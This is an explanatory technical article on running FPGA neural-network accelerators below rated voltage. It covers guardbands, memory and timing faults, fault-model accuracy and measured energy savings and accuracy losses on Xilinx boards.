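# Low-voltage, fault-tolerant AI inference on FPGAs and what it means for safety

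## What is an FPGA accelerator, and why run one below its rated voltage?

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip made without a fixed function. The buyer loads a file that configures its logic, memory and wiring into a particular circuit, and can load a different file later. An accelerator is a circuit that carries out the arithmetic of a neural network. FPGA accelerators suit vehicles, satellites and industrial machines, where electrical power is scarce and results must arrive on time.

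How much power such a chip draws depends heavily on its supply voltage. Manufacturers specify a nominal voltage, V_nom, and set it higher than most chips need most of the time. Undervolting means running the chip below V_nom, usually at an unchanged clock speed. Down to some voltage, the chip works exactly as before and uses far less energy. Slightly below that, it begins to make errors, often with no outward sign, and a few hundredths of a volt lower it stops responding. The term "undervolting" therefore covers both removing voltage margin the chip was not using and knowingly running it where errors occur. Much of the research covers both without clearly marking the change from one to the other. In a machine that can hurt people, this distinction matters more than the amount of energy saved.

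### What the accelerator computes

Inference is the use of a network after training has fixed its weights, the stored numbers that set the strength of each connection. An artificial neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function *f*, such as one that replaces negative values with zero:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

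A layer is a set of neurons that do this to the same inputs, so the whole layer can be computed as one matrix multiplication. Nearly all the work of inference is matrix multiplication.

The operations in a small network are easy to count. *Power and Accuracy of Multi-Layer Perceptrons (MLPs) under Reduced-voltage FPGA BRAMs Operation* (Salami, Unsal and Cristal Kestelman, 2020) uses a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, then layers of 1,024, 512, 256 and 128 neurons, and ten outputs. Multiplying the sizes of neighbouring layers and adding the results gives about 1.49 million weights. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per image, so recognising a single digit takes about three million operations. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for photographs and video, reuse small sets of weights across the picture,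 but the operations are still multiplication and addition.

Software on a desktop computer usually does this arithmetic with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Accelerators mostly use 8-bit integers (INT8), whole numbers from −128 to 127 that share a scale factor, because smaller multipliers take less space and energy. The product of two 8-bit integers often doesn't fit in eight bits, and a sum of thousands of products needs even more room. For this reason, the accelerator simulated in *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs 8-bit multipliers with 32-bit accumulators.

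### The parts of the chip

The smallest piece of logic in an FPGA is the look-up table, a tiny memory that stores the output for every combination of its inputs. A two-input table that stores 0, 0, 0, 1 acts as an AND gate, and one that stores 0, 1, 1, 0 acts as an exclusive-or. Programmable wiring joins the tables into larger circuits. Early FPGAs had no other logic, but modern ones add dedicated arithmetic blocks (DSP blocks) and on-chip memory (Antunes and Podobas, 2025, *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Missions*). Much of that memory is block RAM, or BRAM, which comes in small blocks spread across the chip. On the boards that Salami, Unsal and Cristal Kestelman used, each block is a grid of 1,024 rows and 18 columns.

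An FPGA also has a configuration memory, which the user's circuit does not normally touch. It holds the contents of every look-up table and the setting of every wiring switch. While a wrong bit in BRAM gives a wrong number, one in configuration memory can change the circuit itself, and the change lasts until something rewrites the bit.

Designers can lay out a neural network on an FPGA by giving every layer its own hardware, so that images pass through as on an assembly line, or by building one large array of multipliers and running the layers through it in turn. AMD, which bought the FPGA maker Xilinx in 2022, supplies a ready-made design of the second kind, the Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU). *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems* (Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues, 2025) calls the DPU the de facto standard for neural networks on AMD's reconfigurable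 chips.

The best-known undervolting experiment on a complete accelerator also used it. In *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*, Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020) put three DPUs on a Xilinx ZCU102 development board. The board's chip has four ordinary processor cores, 600,000 look-up tables, 2,520 DSP blocks and 32.1 megabits of BRAM. Each DPU performs up to 4,096 operations per clock cycle at 333 MHz, so the three together can perform about four trillion operations a second.

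A board like this has many separate power supplies, called rails. On the ZCU102, software can adjust 26 of them by sending commands to the voltage regulators over a standard link called PMBus. The VCCINT rail feeds the look-up tables, DSP blocks and wiring, and the VCCBRAM rail feeds the BRAM; both have a nominal voltage of 0.85 V. An experimenter can therefore lower the memory or logic voltage separately, and the choice determines what goes wrong. The digit-reading network kept its weights in BRAM, and the team lowered only the BRAM rail, so the faults occurred in the stored weights. On the ZCU102, the weights are in a memory chip outside the FPGA, and Salami and colleagues focused on VCCINT, which accounted for more than 99.9% of the two rails' combined 12.59 W.

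### Where FPGAs run neural networks

An FPGA is a compromise between a chip designed for one task (an ASIC) and a graphics processor. An ASIC uses less power than an FPGA, but it is expensive to develop and cannot be altered afterwards. A graphics processor is flexible but typically draws considerably more power than an FPGA. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, a 2025 survey, adds that designers can connect an FPGA closely to sensors, which shortens the delay between a camera's image and the network's output.

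The German company STW, for example, sells a vision controller for farm, construction and mining machines that takes up to eight cameras and supports obstacle detection and emergency braking. According to AMD, it runs on a Zynq UltraScale+, the chip family used on the ZCU102 board, and has to work from −40 to +85 °C in a housing sealed against dust and water.

AMD's *Subaru case study* reports that Subaru's current EyeSight system, which brakes before a collision and keeps the car in its lane, also uses a Zynq UltraScale+. But AMD presents AI inference mainly as a feature of the next generation. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, that generation moves to a newer family, Versal, in which the FPGA logic prepares the images and separate "AI Engines" run the network.

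In aviation, the Swiss company Daedalean has developed neural-network systems that spot other aircraft and guide landings. Mobility Engineering's *The Future of Avionics* says its reference design pairs an Intel processor with an Intel FPGA. The company's chief executive told Scerri (2025), in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, that the avionics weigh about four kilograms and draw 200 W, and that he hoped for certification by the end of 2025.

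Satellites have perhaps the strongest reason to save power. Their energy supply is limited, and a chip's waste heat is hard to remove without air, which is one reason Antunes and Podobas consider graphics processors unsuitable for many missions. A satellite that can recognise cloud can save transmission time by not sending pictures of it. In *Evaluating Four FPGA-accelerated Space Use Cases based on Neural Network Algorithms*, Antunes, Al Hafiz and colleagues (2026) ran networks for four space applications on a ZCU104, a sister board of the ZCU102. Inference drew between 1.5 and 6.75 W, and in every case used less energy than the same work on the board's processor.

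Undervolting would be tempting in systems that run on a battery or a solar panel, or that sit in a sealed box, though none of these accounts mentions it.

### Why voltage matters so much

Most of the power that a busy digital chip uses goes into switching. Every wire and transistor gate stores a little charge, and each change from 0 to 1 and back moves that charge from the supply to ground. The dynamic power is therefore approximately

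P ≈ α × C × V² × f

where α is the activity (the share of the circuit that switches in a typical clock cycle), C the total capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. Voltage enters twice because a higher voltage puts more charge on each wire and also gives each unit of charge more energy.

On the ZCU102, Salami and colleagues could lower VCCINT from 0.85 V to an average of 0.57 V before accuracy fell. Dynamic power scales with the square of voltage, so this reduction alone should cut it by a factor of about 2.2. With the clock unchanged, each inference takes as long as before, so its switching energy falls by the same factor.

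Some current also leaks through transistors that are nominally off, even when the accelerator is idle. The formula doesn't include this static power. Salami and colleagues treat it as proportional to voltage, though the leakage current itself also shrinks as the voltage drops. They measured a 2.6-fold improvement at 0.57 V, more than V² can account for.

### The guardband

At a lower voltage, transistors switch more slowly, so signals take longer to cross the circuit and may not arrive before the next clock tick. The manufacturer therefore sets the rated voltage high enough for signals to arrive in time on every chip it sells, under every permitted condition, for the product's whole life. Most chips, most of the time, could run well below that voltage with signals still arriving in time, and this spare range is called the guardband.

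Manufacturing differences, temperature and variations in supply voltage all use up part of the voltage margin. On three identical ZCU102 boards, the lowest voltage without accuracy loss differed by 31 mV. Temperature changes the speed of transistors, and at low voltage modern chips are slower when cold than when hot. For the low-voltage setting of its newer Versal chips, nominally 0.700 V, AMD's *Versal AI Edge Series Data Sheet* (2026) allows a supply of 0.676 to 0.724 V.

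Besides that slow drift, the voltage dips briefly when a large part of the circuit starts switching at once and draws a surge of current. A dip can end in well under a microsecond, faster than any adjustable regulator can react. The controller in *VolTune* (Ben Ahmed, Hirofuchi and Fukai, 2026) takes 2.3 milliseconds to change the voltage of a supply rail while the FPGA is running.

Transistors also slow down with age, as years of electrical stress trap charge in them. For a 14-nanometre accelerator, Xie and colleagues describe a scheme that starts at 0.90 V and raises the supply whenever signals begin to arrive late; over ten years it may climb to 1.02 V. They simulated a purpose-built chip rather than measuring an FPGA, but the result gives an idea of the scale. A chip may need an extra tenth of a volt in its last year to keep working correctly, even if it doesn't need that margin when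 new.

### Approved ways to use less voltage

AMD permits two grades of its Zynq UltraScale+ chips, -2LE and -1LI, to run at 0.72 V, so running them at that voltage is not undervolting (*Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC Data Sheet*, 2025). The maximum clock speed is lower, however. In the -2 grade, AMD rates the DSP blocks at up to 775 MHz at 0.85 V and 644 MHz at 0.72 V. By the V² rule, the lower voltage saves about 28% of dynamic power at a given clock speed. AMD still vouches for the chip's operation at 0.72 V because it has kept a guardband below that voltage too.

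The ZCU102's chip is a -2E according to its part number, and AMD rates that grade only at 0.85 V, so it is not one of those grades. Salami and colleagues ran its DSP blocks at 666 MHz and saw no accuracy loss down to 0.57 V. AMD doesn't promise a clock speed that high even at 0.72 V, which is 0.15 V higher. The result shows that the rating is cautious, but the experiment also ran the chip well outside it.

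Dynamic voltage and frequency scaling, which phones and laptops routinely use, lowers the voltage and the clock together. Signals slow down but have more time to arrive, so a well-chosen pair of settings produces no errors. Power falls with both V² and f, but each inference takes longer, and the chip leaks current throughout. Salami and colleagues tried slowing the clock below 0.57 V, and at 0.54 V they had to cut it from 333 to 200 MHz to keep the accuracy intact. Undervolting in the strict sense lowers the voltage without slowing the clock, and relies on the guardband or on the network's tolerance of errors.

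### From guardband to crash, and what "safe" means

As the voltage falls at a fixed clock speed, an accelerator passes through four regions. Salami and colleagues defined them in their work on the digit-reading network, for which they lowered the BRAM supply voltage of four older Xilinx boards from its nominal 1 V. The voltages below are averages over those boards.

| Region | BRAM voltage | Faults? | Accuracy |
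|---|---|---|---|
| Guardband | 1.000 to 0.595 V | None observed | Unchanged |
| Masked | 0.595 to 0.575 V | Yes | Unchanged |
| Critical | 0.575 to 0.535 V | Yes, rising fast | Falling |
| Crash | below 0.535 V | No response | No output |

As the supply voltage is lowered, the first hardware fault appears at the first-fault voltage. The minimum no-loss voltage, V_min, is the lowest voltage at which the measured accuracy is the same as at the rated voltage. Below the crash voltage, V_crash, the FPGA stops responding. The guardband, the fault-free range below the rated voltage, spans 405 mV, and the range from the first fault to the crash spans 60 mV.

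In this literature, "safe" generally means that accuracy on a test set did not change, even if the hardware made mistakes. Salami and colleagues call V_min the "minimum safe voltage", and their safe region covers both the guardband and the masked region. At V_min they counted 1.4 faults per megabit of BRAM. The VC707, one of their boards, has about 36 megabits of BRAM, so that rate would mean about 50 wrong bits. The network still read the digits as accurately as before.

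The ZCU102 study uses the word in the same way and does not mark where the first fault occurs. It calls the whole range from 0.85 to 0.57 V the guardband based on accuracy alone, so faults may well occur in part of that range and be masked. *VeSGA* (Tahmasivand, Poursiami and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test on a ZCU104 by comparing the outputs bit by bit. Every result was still identical at a core voltage of about 0.65 V, 23% below the usual 0.85 V. The first timing failure stayed within one small part of the circuit and did not change the accuracy, so it was also masked, but in logic instead of memory. The same test can also be used on a DPU, but the 23% figure does not carry over, because this accelerator classifies graphs using long binary vectors instead of running a neural network, and its 187.5 MHz clock is fairly slow.

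Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence than it sounds. Accuracy is an average, so it stays the same if a fault makes one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right. It also covers only the images in the test set, of which the digit network had 10,000. A test of that size will probably miss an error that affects one image in 20,000, and a camera running at 30 frames a second takes that many images in about eleven minutes.

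## What goes wrong inside the chip when the voltage is too low?

When the voltage is too low, errors in the chip's memory and multipliers usually occur because transistors switch too slowly for the clock. The chance that a test catches an error depends on where it occurs. A faulty memory cell can corrupt the same weight for every image, while a late signal in a multiplier may spoil only the products that need the slowest part of the circuit.

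### From slow transistors to a wrong bit

A transistor in a digital circuit acts as a switch, and the voltage on its control terminal opens or closes it. It conducts well only if that voltage is clearly above a threshold, V_t, and the further above, the more current it passes. To change a wire from 0 to 1, the transistor has to charge the wire up to the supply voltage. At a lower supply voltage the wire needs less charge, but the current shrinks faster than the charge does, so the change takes longer. Engineers often approximate the delay t with a formula known as the alpha-power law:

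t ∝ V / (V − V_t)^α

The numerator, V, represents the charge, and the denominator represents the current. The exponent α, usually between 1 and 2, depends on the manufacturing process.

Suppose, for illustration, that V_t is 0.35 V and α is 1.3. Lowering the supply from 0.85 to 0.57 V then raises the right-hand side from 2.09 to 4.08, so a signal takes roughly twice as long. The delay grows faster at lower voltages. Lowering the supply by 30 mV from 0.85 V adds less than 5% to the delay, whereas lowering it by 30 mV from 0.57 V adds about 15%. This is why undervolting has no visible effect over a wide range of voltages and then causes problems within a few hundredths of a volt.

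The slowdown on the ZCU102 was even steeper, judging by the drop from 333 to 200 MHz it needed at 0.54 V. A threshold above 0.35 V would make the curve steeper, as would voltage lost in the wiring between the regulator and the transistors. The formula explains the shape of the curve but does not reliably predict the voltage at which a particular board will fail.

Slowness turns into error because of the clock. At every clock edge, small storage elements called registers capture whatever value is on their inputs and pass it to the logic behind them. The result has to reach the next register before the next edge, and it has to hold steady for a brief "setup time" before that edge. Slack is the time left over:

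slack = clock period − path delay − setup time

The path with the least slack is the critical path. As the voltage falls, every path gets slower, and the critical path is normally the first to run out of slack. Its register then captures a value that has not finished changing, which is called a timing fault. The circuit is undamaged, and the right value would have arrived a fraction of a nanosecond later, but nothing marks the stored value as wrong.

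Design software calculates the slack of every path before the chip runs. A small experiment from Utah State University, *Understanding Timing Error Characteristics from Overclocked Systolic Multiply–Accumulate Arrays in FPGAs* (2024), lets us compare such a calculation with a real chip. The experiment used an array of four multiply-and-add units, designed for a 125 MHz clock (a period of 8 nanoseconds), on a 28-nanometre Xilinx chip. The critical path had 0.588 nanoseconds of slack, which puts the highest guaranteed clock speed at about 135 MHz, but the test inputs never exercised that path. The output bit that failed first had a minimum slack of 2.046 nanoseconds, so errors might have begun at 168 MHz.

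Faults began at 315 MHz. The team raised the clock speed and left the voltage alone, which gives signals less time rather than slowing them, but it causes the same kind of fault. The gap between 168 and 315 MHz is the guardband expressed in time. The software allows for the hottest permitted chip and the lowest permitted supply voltage, while the real board ran at about 46 °C and its nominal voltage.

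### Faults in memory

BRAM stores each bit in a cell of a few transistors. In a typical memory of this type, a cell being read pulls down the voltage on one of two wires, and a sensing circuit soon detects which one has dropped. At low voltage, a weak cell may not pull the wire down far enough in time. Xilinx does not publish the circuit details of its BRAM, so this is only a likely cause of the faults. This explanation fits the finding that a warmer board made fewer errors, because transistors at very low voltage switch faster when warm.

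Most of what engineers know about these faults comes from one group at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which tested 28-nanometre Xilinx boards with a nominal BRAM voltage of 1 V. In *Fault Characterization Through FPGA Undervolting* (2018), Salami, Unsal and Cristal lowered the BRAM supply in steps of 10 mV and sent the contents of every block to a computer 100 times at each voltage. They saw no faults down to 0.61 V, and they call this lowest fault-free voltage V_min.

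Below 0.61 V, the fault rate rose exponentially. At 0.54 V, with every memory cell on the VC707 board set to 1, an average of 652 bits per megabit (about 0.06%) were read incorrectly. One faulty bit in the board's 32 megabits (counting 16 of the 18 columns in each block) would be a rate of 0.03 per megabit. If the fault rate was at that level at 0.60 V, it grew about fivefold with each 10 mV drop.

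*Exceeding Conservative Limits* (Papadimitriou, Chatzidimitriou and colleagues, 2020) gives the rates for all four boards the group tested. The last column is each rate multiplied by the board's memory capacity.

| Board | BRAM blocks | Faults per megabit at the crash voltage | Wrong bits on the whole chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC707 | 2,060 | 652 | about 21,000 |
| KC705, sample A | 890 | 254 | about 3,500 |
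| ZC702 | 280 | 153 | about 700 |
| KC705, sample B | 890 | 60 | about 800 |

The number of faults also depends on the stored data. Salami, Unsal and Cristal, in *A Demo of FPGA Aggressive Voltage Downscaling*, class the faults as "stuck-at-0", meaning that a failing cell reads as 0 whatever it should hold. A cell that should hold 0 therefore causes no error. When the memory held the weights of the digit-reading network instead of all ones, Salami and colleagues counted 334.7 faults per megabit on a VC707 at 0.54 V. This is about half the 652 counted with all ones, as expected if about half the bits in the weights are ones.

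Reading a 1 as a 0 can be a trivial or serious error, depending on the bit's position. An 8-bit weight of 65 becomes 64 if its lowest bit is misread this way. A weight of −3 is stored as 11111101 in the usual binary format for negative numbers, and it becomes 125 if its first bit is read as 0.

### Where memory faults occur, and why they recur

The faults are very unevenly spread. At 0.54 V, 38.9% of the VC707's blocks had no faults, while 2.84% of the bits in the worst block were wrong. It is less certain how concentrated the faults are. In their work on the digit-reading network, Salami and colleagues reported that more than 90% of the faults were in 1.8% of the blocks.

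The 2018 measurements by Salami and colleagues on a VC707 do not support a figure that extreme. They sorted the blocks into three groups. On average, 0.86% of the bits were wrong in the worst 1.8% of blocks, 0.24% in the next 9.4%, and 0.02% in nearly all the rest. Weighted by group size, these rates put only about 28% of the faults in the worst 1.8% of blocks. Even if all 37 of those blocks had been as bad as the single worst one, they would have held about 17,000 of the 21,000 wrong bits, or 82%. It seems safer to conclude that about a tenth of the blocks hold roughly two-thirds of the faults.

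The pattern of faults depends on the chip, not on the design loaded onto it. When the group recompiled its test design several times, so that the software arranged it differently, the fault rates at each physical location stayed almost identical. The cause must therefore be small manufacturing differences between transistors, so the same voltage may affect the same network more or less depending on which blocks hold its most sensitive weights.

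Most faults affect only one bit in a stored word. *Evaluating Built-in ECC of FPGA on-chip Memories* (Salami, Unsal and Cristal Kestelman, 2019) found that more than 90% of the VC707's faults at 0.54 V were the only fault in their 64-bit word, and another 7% shared a word with one other fault. The BRAM's built-in error correction can repair one wrong bit per word but not two.

*MoRS* (Yüksel, Salami and colleagues, 2021) later analysed the group's fault maps in single rows of 16 cells and found that faulty rows most often had two bad cells, typically eight cells apart. This is hard to reconcile with the 90% figure. A 64-bit word has room for four such rows, so it should contain more pairs than a single row does, unless the memory splits the two bits of a pair between different words. Until someone explains the difference, the 90% figure is best treated as a result for one memory layout.

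A memory cell that fails at one voltage also fails at every lower voltage, so lowering the voltage adds new faults while the existing ones stay in place. Researchers call this the fault inclusion property. Others had already seen it in processor caches, and Salami and colleagues confirmed it for BRAM. As the voltage drops and more cells fail, words with one wrong bit appear first, then words with two, then words with more.

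The faults hardly change at a fixed voltage. Over 100 readings of the VC707 at 0.54 V, the rate stayed between 630 and 669 faults per megabit, and the faults stayed in almost the same places. *FPGAVolt* (Arslan, 2020), a presentation of the Barcelona results, calls such faults permanent at a specific voltage, but adds that their location is fixed only for a given chip and temperature.

Memory faults are hard to catch by running a computation twice and comparing the results, which is a common check. If a weight has a bad bit, both runs read the same wrong weight and produce the same wrong answer. Later images are also processed with that wrong weight. Storing a second copy of the weights in different memory blocks would help, because its faults would be in different places, but the weights would then take up twice the memory.

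### Faults in arithmetic

Arithmetic errors depend much more on the data, because a slow path causes an error only when a signal travels along it. Adding 1 to 126 changes a single binary digit, from 01111110 to 01111111. Adding 1 to 127 changes all eight, because each digit produces a carry that changes the next. In a simple adder, the output passes through 126, 124, 120, 112, 96, 64 and 0 before it settles at 128. A register that captures the output too early stores one of those seven numbers. An adder can therefore get 126 + 1 right and 127 + 1 wrong at the same voltage and clock speed.

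The example also shows why timing faults can be large. The highest digit is worth the most, and it is often the last to become correct because it has to wait for all the carries below it. The accelerator design in *GAVINA* (2025) changes the supply voltage according to the significance, or place value, of the bits it is computing.

The Utah State team saw both effects on its overclocked array. More significant bits generally failed at lower clock speeds than less significant ones, and the lowest bits never failed. The number of wrong bits also depended heavily on the inputs. At 400 MHz, multiplying by the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) still gave the correct result. Two other sets of inputs produced one wrong bit each, and a set of prime numbers produced seven.

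The team was surprised by how few different errors occurred. In its first test, it ran the same matrix multiplication 4,000 times at each clock speed. An output number could in theory take 131,071 wrong values, but at most speeds it took only one or two, and never more than seven. Two neighbouring clock speeds often gave exactly the same wrong numbers. At some slightly higher speed, the output wavered between several values before settling on a new wrong one. The output probably wavers when a signal arrives at almost the same moment as the clock edge, so that tiny disturbances determine whether the register captures the old value or the new one.

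Data-dependent faults are therefore not necessarily random. Running the same image twice sends the same numbers through the same multipliers in the same order, and may well reproduce the same errors. A second run would mainly catch errors from signals that arrive close to the clock edge. A different image changes the numbers and therefore the errors, while a bad memory cell keeps affecting the same weight.

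These results may not carry over to a full accelerator. They come from a single board and four multiply-and-add units, while the accelerator on the ZCU102 performs thousands of operations per cycle. The team also reset the array before every calculation. A working accelerator doesn't, so the values one multiplication leaves on the wires affect which signals have to change for the next. Whether a multiplication gives the correct product could then depend on the one before it, which would make the errors more varied than they were in Utah. Undervolting could make them more varied still, since the supply voltage dips by different amounts as the load changes.

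### Hangs and altered circuits

The faults described so far produce wrong numbers in the datapath, the circuits that store and compute them. Faults can also affect the control path, which determines what happens and when. It includes the counters that track the current row, the circuits that generate memory addresses, and the "handshakes" in which one block signals that data are ready and waits for another to accept them. If a handshake signal is lost, both blocks can wait for each other indefinitely, and the accelerator hangs.

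Tahmasivand and colleagues saw both parts fail on their graph classifier. The ZCU104's voltage regulator could not go below 0.65 V, where the results were still correct, so they raised the clock speed from 187.5 MHz instead. At 214 MHz the first wrong bits appeared, in one of the six processing units and in the block that the design software had identified as critical. At 230 MHz most of that unit's bits were wrong. The classifier still gave usable answers on five of its six datasets, but on the sixth it hung during a handshake. At 250 MHz a second unit failed, and the circuit that moves data in and out of the chip locked up, so they had to reprogram the FPGA to recover it.

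The alpha-power law roughly converts these clock speeds into voltages. With the illustrative constants used earlier and the clock held at 187.5 MHz, the same timing shortfalls would occur at about 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57 V. By this estimate, only about 20 mV separate the first wrong bit from the first hang, so a design that deliberately accepts wrong numbers would have very little room to lower the voltage before it stopped working.

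A simple timer can detect a hang, because no result arrives. But control faults can also cause silent errors, which are wrong results with no sign that anything failed. If a late signal corrupts a memory address, the accelerator may do correct arithmetic on the wrong weights, and if a counter stops one row early, the sum is incomplete. Checking each multiplication would not reveal either error.

A wrong bit in configuration memory changes the circuit itself. For instance, if the second bit in an AND gate's look-up table flips, the table changes from 0, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 1, 0, 1, and the gate copies one of its inputs. A flipped wiring bit can disconnect a signal or join two that should be separate. Raising the voltage again does not correct the bit.

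Most research on flipped configuration bits concerns radiation. In his doctoral thesis, Kvasnička (2013) studied flips caused by heavy ions and other particles. Most did not change what the design did, probably because a typical design leaves much of the chip's wiring and logic unused. Some could still cause a failure, even in designs protected by codes. This work does not show that low voltage flips configuration bits. The Barcelona measurements don't show whether it does, because the group lowered only the BRAM supply voltage and checked only the BRAM's contents.

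The crash may also involve the chip's configuration. Papadimitriou and colleagues report that at the crash voltage the FPGA stops responding and its DONE pin, which normally indicates that the chip has loaded its configuration, switches off. Salami and colleagues suspect that the manufacturer set the crash voltage deliberately to protect the chip. The four boards lend this some support, because they all stopped at 0.53 or 0.54 V even though their fault rates at that point differed by a factor of up to eleven. If they are right, the crash is a built-in shutdown, and its voltage indicates little about how badly the memory is already failing.

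### How well do random bit flips imitate real faults?

Few researchers have a board they can undervolt, so many simulate the faults by flipping bits at random in a network's weights. Yüksel and colleagues tested this practice against the Barcelona fault maps. They compared three ways of corrupting the weights of two small image-recognition networks:

- the measured maps themselves;
- a random model, with the right number of bad bits and of faulty blocks, but with the bad bits scattered evenly within those blocks;
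- their own model, MoRS, which also imitates how many rows and columns are faulty and how far apart the bad cells lie.

The random model was off by as much as 23.2 percentage points of accuracy, while MoRS was off by at most 6.21. Averaged over all tests, MoRS was about three times closer to the measured maps.

The gap was largest with 8-bit weights at 0.56 V, probably in part because of the memory layout. A row of 16 cells holds two 8-bit weights, so two faults eight cells apart hit the same bit in both weights. The measured faults also tended to lie in the first cells of a row, where they do the most harm if the designer stores the most significant bit first. Storing the bits in the opposite order made the networks more resilient. A model that scatters faults evenly doesn't capture these effects.

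The size of the error depends heavily on the network, though. With single-bit weights, the random model was as good as MoRS, and both were within 0.03 points of the measured maps. The random model did worst on an 8-bit network that was only 83% accurate before any faults, compared with 99% for the 32-bit version. All three methods also ran in software. Even the "real" results came from injecting measured memory faults into a simulated network, so the comparison covers only memory.

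Random flips are probably a worse imitation of faults in arithmetic. Real timing faults depend on the inputs, affect the higher bits more often and repeat the same few wrong values. In the control path, random flips can miss the problem completely. Tahmasivand and colleagues first simulated their classifier with random flips in its data, and even with one bit in ten wrong it lost no more than 1.4 points of accuracy. The real chip still hung at 230 MHz. The simulation could not reproduce this failure because it flipped only data bits and did not include the handshake.

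## How much energy is saved on real boards, and how much accuracy is lost?

The fullest measurements of a complete neural-network accelerator still come from the ZCU102 experiment by Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020). Lowering the logic voltage from 850 to 570 mV gave 2.6 times as many operations per joule, averaged over three boards and five networks, with no measured loss of accuracy. Lowering it another 30 mV gave at most 43% more, and accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. Most of the saving therefore comes from removing unused voltage margin, and tolerating errors adds fairly little.

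### Five image classifiers on three boards

Each board had the accelerator described earlier, with three DPUs at 333 MHz using 8-bit integers. The team ran five well-known image classifiers on it and lowered the voltage on the VCCINT rail. Each result is the average of ten runs, which hardly differed.

| Network | Task | Classes | Size of weights | Accuracy at 850 mV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet | Small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 8.7 MB | 86% |
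| GoogleNet | Small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 6.6 MB | 91% |
| AlexNet | Dogs versus cats | 2 | 233.2 MB | 92.5% |
| ResNet50 | Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 102.5 MB | 68.8% |
| Inception | Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 107.3 MB | 65.1% |

The last column is the baseline for every accuracy loss reported below. For some of the networks, this baseline is already lower than the published accuracy. ResNet50 reaches 76% in the literature, about seven points more than it did on these boards at their rated voltage. "No accuracy loss" at 570 mV therefore means no loss compared with the same board at its rated voltage.

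The average V_min of 570 mV is a third below the nominal 850 mV. Salami and colleagues cite margins of 12% to 35% for processors, graphics chips and ordinary computer memory, so the FPGA is near the top of that range. At unchanged speed, a 2.6-fold efficiency gain means that on-chip power fell from 12.59 W to about 4.8 W. The team also cites estimates that FPGA accelerators are at least ten times less efficient than purpose-built chips. Removing the guardband would reduce that gap to about fourfold.

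V_min hardly changed from one network to another, so somebody who swaps one image classifier for another on this DPU should expect roughly the same V_min. Salami and colleagues conclude more broadly that the 2.6-fold gain is available to any application on the same FPGA. The experiment doesn't establish this, because all five networks ran on the same DPU and so used the same multipliers, wiring and critical paths. A different circuit on the same chip has different critical paths and may fail at a higher or lower voltage.

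### The last 30 millivolts

Below 570 mV, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster, until at about 540 mV the classifiers did no better than random guessing, which is right 50% of the time for dogs and cats, 10% for CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for ImageNet. The whole decline spans about 30 mV, less than the 48 mV range AMD allows for a Versal chip's supply voltage.

ResNet50 and Inception lost accuracy sooner than the other networks, and Salami and colleagues attribute this to the two networks' larger number of parameters. That explanation looks incomplete, because the table above shows that AlexNet has more than twice as many megabytes of weights as either of them. But AlexNet only has to distinguish dogs from cats, while ResNet50 and Inception have to choose among a thousand classes. They are also the deepest of the five networks, with 50 and 22 layers, though GoogleNet has 21. With five networks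 and three tasks, the experiment can't separate the effect of network size from that of task difficulty.

The team also tested two common ways to make a network more efficient, and reports the results for VGGNet. One is quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits. The baseline already used 8 bits, and the team went no lower than 4 because with 3 or fewer the network lost a lot of accuracy even at 850 mV. Using fewer bits gave more operations per joule at every voltage, but also larger accuracy losses below V_min.

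Pruning removes connections that contribute little to the result. The pruned network was more efficient because it needed fewer operations, and undervolting reduced its power at about the same rate as the unpruned network's. But faults reduced its accuracy more, and the FPGA crashed at 555 mV instead of 540 mV. If V_min stayed near 570 mV, pruning halved the critical region from about 30 mV to 15 mV.

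The Barcelona group suspected that the manufacturer had built a fixed shutdown voltage into its older boards. On the ZCU102, however, the crash voltage depended on which network was running, which should not happen with a fixed shutdown. At least the higher-voltage crash, at 555 mV, therefore looks more like a hang in the control path than a protective cut-off.

### Slowing the clock instead of accepting errors

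Below V_min, an engineer can slow the clock instead of accepting errors, and Salami and colleagues tested this too. They lowered the voltage in 5 mV steps and, at each step, searched in 25 MHz steps for the fastest clock that left accuracy unchanged. The fastest clock was 300 MHz at 565 mV, 250 MHz from 560 to 545 mV, and 200 MHz at 540 mV.

The first two steps made efficiency slightly worse than at V_min, by 3% and 1%. The slower clock first improved efficiency at 555 mV, and at 540 mV it gave 25% more operations per joule than at V_min. Throughput fell less than the clock speed did. At 200 MHz, 60% of the full clock, the accelerator did 70% of the work per second, presumably because it spends part of its time waiting for external memory that did not slow down.

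The following table gives the power and energy for the two on-chip rails, based on these averages. The figures in watts are calculated from the 12.59 W at nominal voltage and the published ratios.

| Setting | On-chip power | Time per image | Energy per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 mV, 333 MHz | 12.6 W | 1 | 100% | Baseline |
| 570 mV, 333 MHz | 4.8 W | 1 | 38% | Unchanged |
| 540 mV, 200 MHz | 2.7 W | 1.43 | 31% | Unchanged |
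| 540 mV, 333 MHz | 3.4 W | 1 | 27% | Near chance |

The last two rows use the same voltage. In the last row, the network runs at full speed but only guesses, so nobody would choose that setting. The row above it preserves accuracy but takes 43% longer. The full-speed setting performs about 14% more operations per joule (1.43/1.25), a difference of four percentage points when measured against the energy used at nominal voltage. A usable setting somewhere between 570 and 540 mV would gain less than 43% in operations per joule.

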